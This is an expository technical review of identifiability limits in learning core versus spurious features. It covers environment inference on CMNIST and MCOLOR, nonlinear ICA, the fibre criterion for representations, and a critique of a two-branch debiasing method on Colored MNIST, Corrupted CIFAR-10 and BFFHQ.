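The most accurate rule for this pool is to follow the colour, which is right in 0.2125/0.325, or about 65%, of the cases where shape and colour disagree. This rule is 85% accurate in any environment if colour is core, but if shape is core, the rule's accuracy falls to 10% in an environment where only 10% of the colours match the label.

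Environment labels would let us tell which feature is core, because they preserve differences that pooling averages out. If shape is core, it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. If colour is core, it matches the label 85% of the time in both, while shape matches it 80% of the time in the first and 70% in the second.

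### The general theorem

In Theorem 1, Lin and colleagues extend the example to any pooled distribution $P(X,Y)$ of the kind described above. For every such distribution, there is a second division of the features into core and spurious that generates exactly the same $P(X,Y)$ but puts at least one truly spurious feature in the "core" set.

The proof exchanges the roles of the features. For a single core feature, the chain rule of probability gives

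$$P(C)\,P(Y\mid C)\,P(S\mid Y,C)\;=\;P(S)\,P(Y\mid S)\,P(C\mid Y,S).$$

The left-hand side starts with the core feature, followed by the label and then the spurious feature, and the right-hand side reverses this order. To make the right-hand side a causal account, we need a rule that produces $Y$ from $S$ and independent noise. One always exists, because we can draw a number $\eta$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and take the $\eta$-quantile of the distribution of $Y$ given $S$. The same method produces $C$ from $Y$ and $S$. In the example, this gives the second account, where the shape matches the label with probability 0.6375/0.85 = 0.75 when the colour matches and 0.1125/0.15 = 0.75 when it doesn't.

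If there are several core features, the proof reclassifies only one of them as non-core, so the false account can still be right about the others.

The theorem assumes the label is a single number but doesn't restrict the rule or the noise. The exchanged rule could be very contrived, and an analyst who knew that the true rule was simple might reject it. Knowing this would not help in the example, because both accounts use the same simple steps. The proof constructs only the pooled distribution and doesn't divide it into environments, but in the example any two proportions that average 0.75 give such a division. The theorem covers only what a learner can infer from inputs and labels, so it doesn't apply to a person who knows what "waterbird" means and can point to the bird.

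### The same methods on CMNIST and MCOLOR

Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each account. In CMNIST (Colored MNIST), shape is the core feature. MCOLOR follows the second account, so colour is core and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

They compared four methods:

- Ordinary training (ERM) uses the pooled data as they are.
- Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), which *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes, divides the data into the environments that most violate invariance, judged with an ERM model, and then looks for features that are stable across them.
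- Learning from Failure (LfF), from *Learning from Failure* (2020), trains a network with more weight on the examples that a first, biased network gets wrong.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' method for finding stable features, receives the true environment labels.

The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the test accuracies. A network that always follows shape would score 75% on the CMNIST test set, and one that always follows colour would score 10%. On MCOLOR the corresponding scores are 10% and 85%. If a network follows colour in a fraction $q$ of the cases where shape and colour disagree, its expected accuracy is $0.75-0.65q$ on CMNIST and $0.10+0.75q$ on MCOLOR. Setting the expected accuracy equal to the measured accuracy gives an estimate of $q$.

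| Method | Test accuracy, CMNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR | Follows colour, CMNIST | Follows colour, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 93% | 93% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% | 83% | 86% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 12% | 10% |
| IRM, true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% | 13% | 100% |

The three methods without environment labels behaved almost identically on both datasets because the pooled training data have the same distribution. ERM and LfF relied on colour and EIIL relied on shape, so each scored well only on the dataset where that feature was core. Only IRM switched features between datasets. Its training accuracy also changed, from 71.4% on CMNIST to 84.9% on MCOLOR, while that of the other methods changed by at most 1.5 points.

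EIIL scores slightly better than IRM on CMNIST, but MCOLOR shows that EIIL's score depended on colour being the spurious feature. The CMNIST result therefore doesn't show that environment labels are unnecessary. If a benchmark's spurious feature is always of the same type, a method that discards features of that type can score as well as one that finds core features.

### Earlier theorems for unlabelled data

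Researchers had proved similar results for unlabelled data long before. In nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the observed vector $x=f(s)$ is an unknown, invertible mixture of independent hidden sources $s$, and the aim is to recover the sources from samples of $x$ alone. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions.

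Their construction works like a growth chart. A child's height depends on age, but the child's height percentile among children of the same age does not, because the percentiles are spread evenly at every age. For any two observed variables one can likewise define

$$y_1=F(x_1),\qquad y_2=F(x_2\mid x_1),$$

where $F(x_1)$ is the proportion of the data with a smaller value of the first variable, and $F(x_2\mid x_1)$ is the same proportion for the second variable among points with the same $x_1$. The new variables are independent and uniform. But $y_1$ is only a rescaled copy of $x_1$, so if $x_1$ mixes bird and background, $y_1$ does too. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), which restates the proof, notes that one can follow this step with any map of the unit square to itself that preserves the uniform distribution, and each such map gives another solution. The construction even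 produces independent components when the true sources are dependent, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out.

For linear mixtures, non-Gaussian sources are identifiable up to order and scale, which is why rotating the square of uniform points by 45 degrees was detectable. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that non-Gaussianity is not enough to identify the sources when the mixture may be nonlinear.

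Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a version that applies directly to learned representations. If the true factors $z$ are independent and have a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor. They construct them by bending each factor into a Gaussian, rotating, and bending back:

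$$f(z)=F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big).$$

Here $F$ turns each factor into its percentile, $\Phi^{-1}$ turns percentiles into standard Gaussian values, and $A$ is a rotation or reflection with no zero entries. For two factors that are uniform between −1 and 1, take $A$ to be the 45-degree rotation. Then $f$ leaves $(0,0)$ in place and moves $(0.5,0)$ to about $(0.37,0.37)$, so changing only the first factor changes both new coordinates. The new points still fill the same square evenly. A generator that takes $f(z)$ as its input, undoes $f$ and then applies the original generator produces exactly the same images, so we can't tell from the images whether $z$ or $f(z)$ is the true set of factors.

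Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the method. Without labels for the factors, they found no reliable way to tell which models had separated them well. But the theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the structure of real data may lead some models to the true factors in practice. Other work restores identifiability by restricting the mixing function, as *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does, or by using data from several environments, an approach that *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) notes.

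A learner can use class labels to find which features predict the label, but this can still leave it unclear which feature is core. In Lin and colleagues' example, the learner receives shape and colour as two clean bits, with nothing to unmix, and still can't tell which one is core. A method that starts from raw images and a single pool of labels has to both unmix the features and identify which are core.

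### Whether the spurious feature is easier to learn

The two accounts fit the data equally well, but one may be more plausible in practice. A network can often learn to recognise a background or a colour with less training than it needs for a shape. If spurious features are usually easier to learn, an analyst could treat the feature a network learns first as spurious.

The training curves in *Learning from Failure* support part of this. For the biases that the paper calls malignant, the loss on bias-aligned examples soon fell close to zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before falling. For benign biases, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. The paper attributes this difference to malignant biases being easier to learn than the intended task. This makes sense, since a network is unlikely to use a spurious feature that is harder to learn than the core one.

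Even if every harmful spurious feature is easy to learn, some easy features are core. Colour, for example, is easy to learn and distinguishes a red traffic light from a green one. Colour is also the core feature in MCOLOR, so the assumption that easy features are spurious fails there, though it holds in CMNIST. The pooled training data have the same distribution in both cases, so colour is equally easy to learn, and no measurement of learning speed on those data could show whether it is core or spurious.

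EIIL similarly assumes that its first-stage model relies mainly on the spurious feature. In both datasets that model would rely on colour. The second stage then divides the data so that colour looks unstable and discards it, even though colour is the core feature in MCOLOR.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues tested the assumption by varying how often the core and spurious features each agreed with the label. Each example had one number for each feature, and the two were built in much the same way. The spurious feature's rate of agreement differed between two halves of the training data, and the table gives the average. The accuracies are means over four test environments. In two of them, the spurious feature usually disagreed with the label.

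| Core feature agrees | Spurious feature agrees | ERM | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 68.7% | 50.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| 80% | 85% | 59.7% | 64.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 55.9% | 68.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 52.9% | 70.1% |

EIIL beat ordinary training only when the spurious feature was the stronger predictor, and its advantage grew with the gap. When the core feature was stronger, EIIL did much worse than ordinary training and fell to 16.8% in its worst test environment. (The experiment varies how predictive the features are rather than how hard they are to extract, but a first-stage model may come to rely on the wrong feature for either reason.)

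Results on less artificial data are also mixed. EIIL raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8% in classifying land cover from satellite data, with training locations outside Africa and test locations in Africa. Lin and colleagues suspect that its first stage had learned the spurious features as intended. But EIIL doubled the mean squared error of ordinary training, from 0.48 to 0.96, in predicting house prices, with older houses for training and newer ones for testing. So the assumption may be reasonable where an analyst knows something about the likely shortcuts, but relying on it can make predictions much worse where it fails.

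*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes a different assumption, about how strongly the core and spurious parts of a graph are each linked to the label. In its example, the parameter that governs the core part's link is 0.2 in both environments, and the spurious part's is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. When the environments are pooled, both parameters equal 0.2, so the two parts predict the label equally well. MoleOOD and GIL, two existing methods for inferring environments, did worse than ordinary training on such data. The paper therefore assumes that the same part is the stronger predictor in every environment, which rules out this tie. This assumption alone doesn't identify the core feature, because one still has to know whether the stronger predictor is core or spurious. In both of Lin and colleagues' accounts, for example, colour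 is the stronger predictor in every training environment.

*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) presents EDNIL, a later method that infers environments without supervision. The paper objects that Lin and colleagues' remedy, which uses side information such as the time or place of each observation, requires human effort to choose that information well. But Theorem 1 applies to any method that uses only pooled inputs and labels, so EDNIL too can find the core features only where the data satisfy a further assumption. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) still relies on side information when environment labels are missing.

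### When the two features never disagree

In Lin and colleagues' example, shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of the images. These images at least show that the label follows colour more often than shape when the two conflict. If the features never disagreed in training, a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour would give the same output for every training image. The data would then not determine how to classify a conflicting image, let alone which feature is core.

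Environment labels would not help distinguish two features that agree in 100% of the pooled data. The features must also agree in 100% of each environment, so any test of stability gives the same result for both. Giving more weight to exceptions would not help either, because there are none. What the network learns then depends on its inductive biases, which is why the networks trained on perfectly correlated Dominoes images used the digit. To change the outcome, someone has to supply examples in which the two features disagree, or specify which feature to use.

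Lin and colleagues discuss another extreme case, in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the spurious feature does not. A network can then reach perfect accuracy from the core feature alone. But if its representation also contains the spurious feature, the label is still certain in every environment, so a penalty for instability is zero and does not remove the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues think this case is uncommon because labels are usually noisy. Labels are noisy in Colored MNIST, but in Waterbirds the bird determines the label except where the dataset contains a labelling error. Even with known environments, a stable and accurate predictor for such data could still represent the background.

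## A correct predictor does not fix the representation behind it

A classifier can ignore the background of every photograph when making predictions and still encode it in its representation. This cannot be determined from the loss, which depends only on the predictions, because many pairs of representation and head make the same predictions. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) works out which properties of a representation can still be inferred from the predictor.

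### The fibre criterion

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of admissible pairs $(h,c)$ of a representation and a head. What counts as admissible depends on what the analyst assumes, for example about the architecture. The map $\Pi$ takes each pair to its predictor,

$$\Pi(h,c)=c\circ h,$$

where two predictors count as the same if they agree on all inputs except a set of probability zero. The *fibre* of a predictor $f$ is the set of all admissible pairs that $\Pi$ takes to $f$.

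Suppose the input has two parts, $U$ and $V$, and the prediction $a(U)$ depends only on $U$. One pair stores $U$ and applies $a$ to it. Another stores $(U,V)$ and applies $a$ to the first entry. Both pairs lie in the same fibre, although only the first discards $V$.

A property $\mathcal{P}$ of the representation, such as "does not change with the background", is identifiable from the predictor if all pairs in the same fibre agree on it. By the theorem, this holds exactly when some rule $\overline{\mathcal{P}}$ determines the property from the predictor alone, so that $\mathcal{P}(h)=\overline{\mathcal{P}}(c\circ h)$ for every admissible pair.

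To prove this, first suppose such a rule exists. Then it must give the same answer for any two pairs with the same predictor. Conversely, suppose the pairs in each fibre agree. Then we can define $\overline{\mathcal{P}}(f)$ by picking any pair in the fibre of $f$ and checking whether its representation has the property. The rule is well defined because every pair in the fibre gives the same answer.

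Sevetlidis presents this as an instance of a general principle about identification, which is not specific to neural networks. Two admissible pairs with the same predictor but different values of the property are enough to refute an inference from predictor to representation. More data can't make the inference valid, as with any failure of identifiability. The loss provides even less information than the predictor, because different predictors can have the same loss.

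### Appending a statistic

There is a simple way to produce two such pairs. Take any pair $(h,c)$ and any statistic $q(x)$ of the input, append the statistic to the representation, and let the head ignore it:

$$h^q(x)=(h(x),\,q(x)),\qquad c^q(u,v)=c(u).$$

Then $c^q(h^q(x))=c(h(x))$ for every $x$. Suppose $h$ describes only the bird, and $q$ records whether the background is land or water. The representation $h$ contains no background information, but $h^q$ does. The two predictors still have the same loss, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, and they respond the same way to a bird pasted onto a new background. Even a counterfactually invariant predictor can therefore have a representation that contains the whole background.

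A network of fixed width cannot add a coordinate, so the enlarged pair is not admissible. The same problem can still arise, because the network's head may already ignore most of the representation. A linear head with two classes computes the scores $w_1\cdot h$ and $w_2\cdot h$, and the predicted probabilities depend only on their difference, $(w_1-w_2)\cdot h$. If the representation has 512 coordinates, as in the small image network ResNet-18, changes along the 511 directions perpendicular to $w_1-w_2$ have no effect on the probabilities. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove a general version for language models that predict the next word or word fragment. Two such models give the same probabilities exactly when the parts of their representations that affect the output are related by an invertible linear map, and the remaining parts can be distorted arbitrarily.

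Sevetlidis also applied the construction to trained networks, including one that had learned to detect smiling in CelebA's face photographs. Appending each of the other 39 attributes in turn raised a linear probe's score for that attribute by an average of 0.137, to a perfect 1.000, without changing any of the network's predictions. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it. Appending a random number or a shuffled copy of the attribute had almost no effect.

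The perfect scores follow from the construction, as Sevetlidis acknowledges, so the scores before anything was appended are more informative. The smile detector's original representation already gave a score of 0.949 for the attribute "male". In PACS, a collection of object images from four domains, a probe identified the domain 94.9% of the time from a network trained only to recognise the objects. Ordinary training had therefore left a great deal of information beyond the label in these representations.

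### Waterbirds models with matched performance

To see how much representations differ when nobody builds the difference in by hand, Sevetlidis trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds with ordinary training (ERM) and with several added constraints:

- a deterministic bottleneck, which limits the capacity of the representation;
- a variational information bottleneck, which makes the representation noisy and penalises the information it keeps about the input;
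- an augmentation penalty, which discourages the representation from changing when the image is transformed;
- a supervised contrastive loss, which draws together the representations of images with the same label.

All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and had a linear head. Each method used ten random seeds. For each seed, the study selected the constrained model whose validation accuracy and cross-entropy loss were closest to the ERM model's, with tolerances of one percentage point and 0.05, respectively.

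The table gives means over the seeds for three measures of performance, then three of the representation. The background probe is a linear classifier, scored by its average accuracy on the two kinds of background, so guessing gives 50%. The shift is the relative distance the representation moves when the image is transformed. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the representation's variance is spread.

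| Training | Test accuracy | Cross-entropy | Worst group | Background probe | Shift | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.7% | 0.375 | 59.0% | 88.7% | 0.387 | 35.7 |
| Deterministic bottleneck | 88.3% | 0.339 | 55.2% | 82.1% | 0.278 | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 0.298 | 54.5% | 85.5% | 0.444 | 1.8 |
| Augmentation penalty | 89.0% | 0.340 | 63.1% | 89.3% | 0.326 | 20.8 |
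| Contrastive loss | 88.8% | 0.334 | 60.0% | 89.3% | 0.361 | 18.7 |

Test accuracy varied by only 1.3 points between methods, while effective rank varied about twentyfold. The deterministic bottleneck lowered the probe's accuracy in reading the background by 6.6 points, and the variational bottleneck lowered it by 3.2. The other two constraints raised it slightly. A sixth method, an adversarial one meant to remove the background, lowered the effective rank by 32.3 but the probe's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

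A probe could still identify the background 82% of the time from a representation with an effective rank of about 2, so a compact representation isn't necessarily free of background information. How much of that 82% is leakage depends on the images used to test the probe. A probe given only a perfect description of the bird would score 91.8% on images with the correlation of the Waterbirds training set, but 50% on images with balanced backgrounds.

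A lower probe score didn't come with better worst-group accuracy either. Compared with ERM, the variational bottleneck had a lower probe score and did worse in the worst group, while the augmentation penalty had a higher probe score and did better. But these gaps of four or five points are smaller than the standard deviation across seeds, which was about 8 to 12 points.

Sevetlidis says that this study illustrates the theorem but does not prove it. The theorem concerns pairs with exactly the same predictor, whereas these models only have similar accuracy and loss, and their worst-group results suggest that they classify some images differently. On the test images, the variational bottleneck's mean cross-entropy was also 0.077 below ERM's, a larger gap than the matching tolerance allowed on the validation images. Some of the differences between representations may therefore reflect differences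 between predictors.

The preprint's appendix compares networks that gave nearly the same predictions. In three example pairs trained on Colored MNIST, the networks disagreed on just under 2% of images. Their similarity on CKA, a measure that equals 1 when two representations differ only by rotation and scale, was 0.86 to 0.89. In three pairs trained on CelebA, the disagreement was just under 5% and the similarity was 0.91 to 0.92. Probe scores differed by at most 0.026 in all six pairs. So training does not always produce very different representations, even though the theorem allows them.

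### Whether ignored information matters

Background information stored in the representation does no harm if the predictor is fixed and its head ignores it. The predictor's output doesn't depend on this information, so it will behave the same way on data with new correlations. Someone who plans to deploy the predictor unchanged can test it directly by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, without examining the representation.

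It is different once somebody trains a new head. Suppose that a representation stores two bits, a reading of the bird that matches the label 90% of the time and an exact record of the background. The original head learned from balanced data and uses only the bird. A second team then fits a new head to photographs in which the two labels are equally common, the background matches the label 95% of the time, and the errors of the two bits are independent given the label. When the bits disagree, the background is more likely to be right, so the new head follows it. Its accuracy is 95% on these photographs and zero on the bias-conflicting ones. Had the representation stored only the bird, the new head would have been right 90% of the time on both. (Retraining the head on balanced data would avoid this problem.)

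Unused information can also hurt performance when the weights change slightly. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) took networks trained on MNIST digits and added hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which left the outputs unchanged. But random noise in the weights made the outgoing weights nonzero, so the extra units affected the output, and test error rose faster than in the original networks.

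The truth of a claim about the representation itself does not depend on whether the head uses the information. If a branch contains information about the background, the claim that it contains none is false, no matter how well the whole network classifies birds.

### Restrictions that restore some inferences

The criterion applies to whatever class of pairs is admissible, so an analyst can make a property identifiable by excluding the pairs that disagree on it. Sevetlidis gives the example of injective heads, which never map two different representations to the same output. Let $g$ be a transformation of the input, such as replacing the background. If every admissible head is injective on the representations that occur, then

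$$h(g(x))=h(x)\iff c(h(g(x)))=c(h(x)).$$

The representation ignores the background exactly when the predictor does, and one can check the predictor from outside.

A narrow bottleneck can keep information that the head ignores out of the representation. If the representation is a single number and the head multiplies it by a nonzero weight, any change in that number changes the score. A representation with two numbers can encode the background again without affecting the score, because a linear head that computes one score from two numbers ignores the direction perpendicular to its weights.

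With more classes, the representation can be wider. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider heads that give class $k$ a probability proportional to $e^{w_k\cdot h(x)}$. If two models $(h,w)$ and $(h',w')$ give the same probabilities, then taking the logarithm of the ratio between class $k$ and class 1 gives

$$(w_k-w_1)\cdot h(x)=(w'_k-w'_1)\cdot h'(x).$$

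If a representation has $M$ coordinates and $M$ such equations have linearly independent weight differences on both sides, then $h$ is an invertible linear transformation of $h'$. The same condition makes the head injective. It requires at least $M+1$ classes, so with the two classes of Waterbirds it can hold only for representations with one coordinate. The condition is easier to meet in language models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 chooses between about 50,000 tokens and has representations with a dimension in the order of thousands.

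But the result requires exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any tolerance, there are two models whose predicted distributions differ by less than that tolerance (in average Kullback–Leibler divergence) although no linear map relates their representations. They arrange the class vectors $w_k$ differently in the two models, move the representations to match, and then lengthen the vectors until both models are almost certain of the same label for each input. The arrangement of the classes then affects only the tiny probabilities of the other labels, which contribute almost nothing to the divergence. They also found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. Restricting the architecture therefore allows conclusions about the representations when two models' predictions are identical,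 but not when the models merely have high accuracy or nearly optimal loss.

Knowing which pair in the fibre the training procedure selects can also restore identifiability. Braun and colleagues give an exact account for two-layer linear networks. Without further restrictions, the hidden representations can be almost arbitrary. (In a nonlinear network, they rearranged the representations of 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class in the training set.) But among the linear networks that solve the task with the smallest sum of squared weights, the hidden representation is unique up to rotation and reflection, and it omits every input direction that the solution doesn't need.

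Suppose the target is the bird feature $x_1$, and the background feature $x_2$ is independent of it. One hidden unit stores $ax_1$ and has outgoing weight $1/a$, while another stores $bx_2$ and has outgoing weight zero. The sum of squared weights is $a^2+1/a^2+b^2$, which is smallest when $a=\pm1$ and $b=0$, so minimising it removes the background from the representation. Penalising large weights during training pushes towards such solutions, but Braun and colleagues do not have a comparably complete account of nonlinear networks.

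If the predictor does use the background, choosing the smallest weights will not separate the background from the bird. Suppose the best linear prediction is $0.6x_1+0.4x_2$. In a minimum-weight network with this single output, every active hidden unit computes a multiple of that sum, so each one mixes the two features.

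## What training two branches achieves

The loss does not determine how a single network stores the bird and the background, so researchers have tried giving each feature its own encoder. A *two-branch method* sends the input through two encoders or heads, one meant for core features and one for spurious features. Usually the data has only class labels, so both branches learn to predict the class, and the training procedure has to make them learn different features.

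Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, designed a two-branch method for data without labels for the spurious feature. In their version of Colored MNIST, the classes are the ten digits, and each digit nearly always appears in its own one of ten colours. When about 1% of images are exceptions, the training set contains 54,509 images in their digit's usual colour (bias-aligned) and 491 in a different colour (bias-conflicting).

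A preliminary experiment suggested that the variety of the exceptions matters more than how often they appear in training. When exceptions from the 1% dataset filled half of every batch, the network reached 67.2% accuracy on test images without the correlation. When exceptions made up only 1% of each batch but came from the larger pool of a 5% dataset, it reached 78.0%. This result motivated creating new exceptions by combining the digit of one image with the colour of another, which requires encoding digit and colour separately.

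### How Lee and colleagues train the branches

One encoder produces a code $z_C$ meant to represent the digit, and the other produces a code $z_S$ meant to represent the colour. Each encoder has its own linear head, but both heads receive both codes.

The spurious head learns with the *generalised cross-entropy* loss, $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the training label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times that of the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$. With $q=0.7$, for example, an image with $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient, while one with $p=0.05$ keeps 12%. The branch therefore concentrates on whatever it learns first, which Lee and colleagues assume is the spurious feature.

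The core head uses ordinary cross-entropy, but each image has a weight

$$W=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_S}{\mathrm{CE}_C+\mathrm{CE}_S},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_C$ and $\mathrm{CE}_S$ are the cross-entropies of the core and spurious heads on that image. Suppose most zeros are red. The table works out the weight for a typical zero and for an exception, with made-up probabilities.

| | Red zero (bias-aligned) | Green zero (bias-conflicting) |
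|---|---|---|
| Spurious head's probability for "0" | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Core head's probability for "0" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| $\mathrm{CE}_S$ | 0.010 | 3.91 |
| $\mathrm{CE}_C$ | 0.357 | 1.20 |
| $W$ | 0.027 | 0.76 |

The green zero counts about 28 times as much as the red one. But there are 111 times as many bias-aligned images, so if all images were weighted like these two, the bias-aligned ones would still carry about 80% of the total weight, compared with 10% in balanced data with ten colours. The weights also change during training. If the core head came to give the red zero a probability of 0.99 too, that image's weight would rise to 0.5.

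Lee and colleagues also block the gradients from the core head's loss to the spurious encoder and from the spurious head's loss to the core encoder.

After 10,000 training steps, the method starts shuffling the spurious codes among the images of a batch, so that each $z_C$ is paired with a $z_S$ from another image. The core head must then predict the label of the image that supplied $z_C$, and the spurious head the label of the image that supplied $z_S$. Because most images are bias-aligned, the core code of a red 0 will often be paired with the spurious code of a digit in another color, such as a green 1. The combined code is intended to represent a green 0, possibly with a stroke shape that no green 0 in the training set has.

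### Three reasons for expecting separation

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues argue that the method guarantees separation and give three reasons. One is that the losses differ: the spurious branch's loss favours easy features, while the core branch's loss favours images that the spurious branch gets wrong. This encourages the core encoder to learn the digit, provided that colour is easier to learn, but does not encourage it to discard colour. In the example above, colour still agrees with the label in 80% of the weighted data, so the core branch can lower its loss by using colour.

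Blocking gradients also doesn't keep the spurious encoder from learning core features or the core encoder from learning spurious ones, although Lee and colleagues say it does. It only stops an encoder from learning a feature because that feature lowers the other head's loss. Each encoder still sees the whole image, and its own head is trained to predict the same label. The digit predicts that label in every image and the colour does so in 99% of them, so either encoder can learn both features from its own loss.

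The remaining reason is the swapping, which shuffles $z_S$ so that it has no systematic link to the label the core head predicts. The core head therefore learns to ignore $z_S$, and the spurious head likewise learns to ignore $z_C$. Swapping determines which code each head uses, but not what the encoder puts into that code.

The three together do not guarantee separation. Suppose we start with a perfectly separated network and, as in Sevetlidis's construction, add information that the heads ignore, putting the colour in $z_C$ and the digit in $z_S$. The predictions on original and swapped codes stay the same, as does every term of the loss, but each code now contains both digit and colour.

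### Colour that the swap leaves in place

Swapping also does not discourage the core head from using any colour stored in $z_C$. Suppose $z_C$ stores "zero, red", where red is the usual colour for zeros, and the method combines it with the spurious code "green" from another image. The result is "zero, red, green", and the correct answer for the core head is still 0. A core head that predicts the digit from the red in $z_C$ therefore still answers correctly. In the 1% dataset, predicting from the colour in $z_C$ gives the right answer for 99% of the swapped codes, the same as without swapping.

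Such a code is a new exception only if $z_C$ does not contain the colour, so the augmentation requires the separation it is meant to help create. It might even make the separation worse, because once colour in $z_S$ is useless to the core head, the core encoder can still lower the loss by putting colour into $z_C$.

Lee and colleagues recognise part of this dependence, and they delay the swapping because codes that are still mixed act as noise. On Colored MNIST with 1% of exceptions, the two branches reached 74.0% accuracy without swapping, 72.3% with swapping from the start, and 81.7% with swapping after 10,000 steps. So after 10,000 steps the codes were separate enough for swapping to help on this dataset, though the improvement in accuracy doesn't show how much colour was left in $z_C$.

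### Cluster plots and decoded images

Lee and colleagues plotted the codes in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. For Colored MNIST, the core codes form clusters by digit and the spurious codes form clusters by colour. The core codes therefore differ mainly by digit. But colour could still cause smaller differences within each cluster, which a two-dimensional plot can easily hide.

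They also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the two codes, without changing the encoders. When they replaced the spurious code of a Colored MNIST image, the decoded digit changed colour and kept its shape. This is good evidence that $z_S$ contains the colour and that the decoder takes the shape from $z_C$. It does not rule out a second copy of the colour in $z_C$, because the decoder may use only one of the copies.

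A repeat of the experiment used BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age is the core feature and gender the spurious one. All but 96 of the 19,200 training images show a young woman or an old man. Swapping the codes changed the apparent gender or age of many decoded faces. This time the decoder was also trained with an adversarial loss that rewards realistic images, so some details of a face may come from patterns the decoder learned in training and not from the codes.

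### Accuracy before and after swapping

The most direct numerical evidence is each head's accuracy on original and swapped pairs of codes. The third dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, has ten object classes and uses ten image corruptions, such as blur or frost, as the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Core feature, original | Core feature, swapped | Spurious feature, original | Spurious feature, swapped |
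|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.08% | 71.40% | 98.07% | 94.29% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.63% | 35.14% | 74.16% | 76.46% |
| BFFHQ | 57.40% | 58.40% | 49.00% | 51.60% |

The small changes show that each head relies mainly on its own code. Lee and colleagues take them as a sign that the codes are well separated, but a mixed code can also pass this test perfectly. If $z_C$ contained both digit and colour and the core head ignored $z_S$, swapping would have no effect.

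For Colored MNIST, swapping codes between images lowers accuracy from 76.08% to 71.40%. The test images lack the strong correlation between colour and digit found in the training set. If colour and digit are independent in the test images and each code contains only its own feature, swapped pairs are as typical as original ones, and accuracy should stay the same apart from sampling error. The drop suggests that the two codes of an image have something more in common. For example, both may depend on the shape of the digit.

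Lee and colleagues test BFFHQ only on bias-conflicting images, which are images of old women and young men. The spurious head learned from age labels, so its answer "young" counts as "female" and "old" as "male". For a young man, the answer "young" is correct for age but wrong for gender. On these images, every correct answer for gender is therefore a wrong answer for age, and vice versa. If the accuracies in the table come from this test set, the spurious head's 49% accuracy for gender means 51% accuracy for age.

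A spurious branch that isolated gender would score close to 100% for gender on these faces. A score of about 50% is no evidence that the branch has isolated gender, because random guessing would give the same result, as would a head that followed gender for half of the faces and age for the other half.

The core head gets the age right for 57.4% of these faces, so its answer matches the gender for the other 42.6%. Replacing the spurious code hardly changes these rates, so the errors must come from $z_C$. Either $z_C$ contains gender and the core head uses it, or $z_C$ describes age poorly.

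### Gains in accuracy, then and since

Whatever the codes contain, the method improved accuracy in the original experiments. The next table compares it with ordinary training and with *Learning from Failure* (LfF), which uses the same weights but trains two separate networks and does no swapping. The BFFHQ test set contains only bias-conflicting images.

| Dataset | Exceptions in training | Ordinary training | LfF | Lee and colleagues |
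|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 65.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 81.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4% | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 63.9% |

The gains over LfF are large on Colored MNIST, where digit and colour are easiest to tell apart, and smaller on the other two datasets. The largest of these smaller gains is 3.4 points, on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% exceptions, a setting not in the table.

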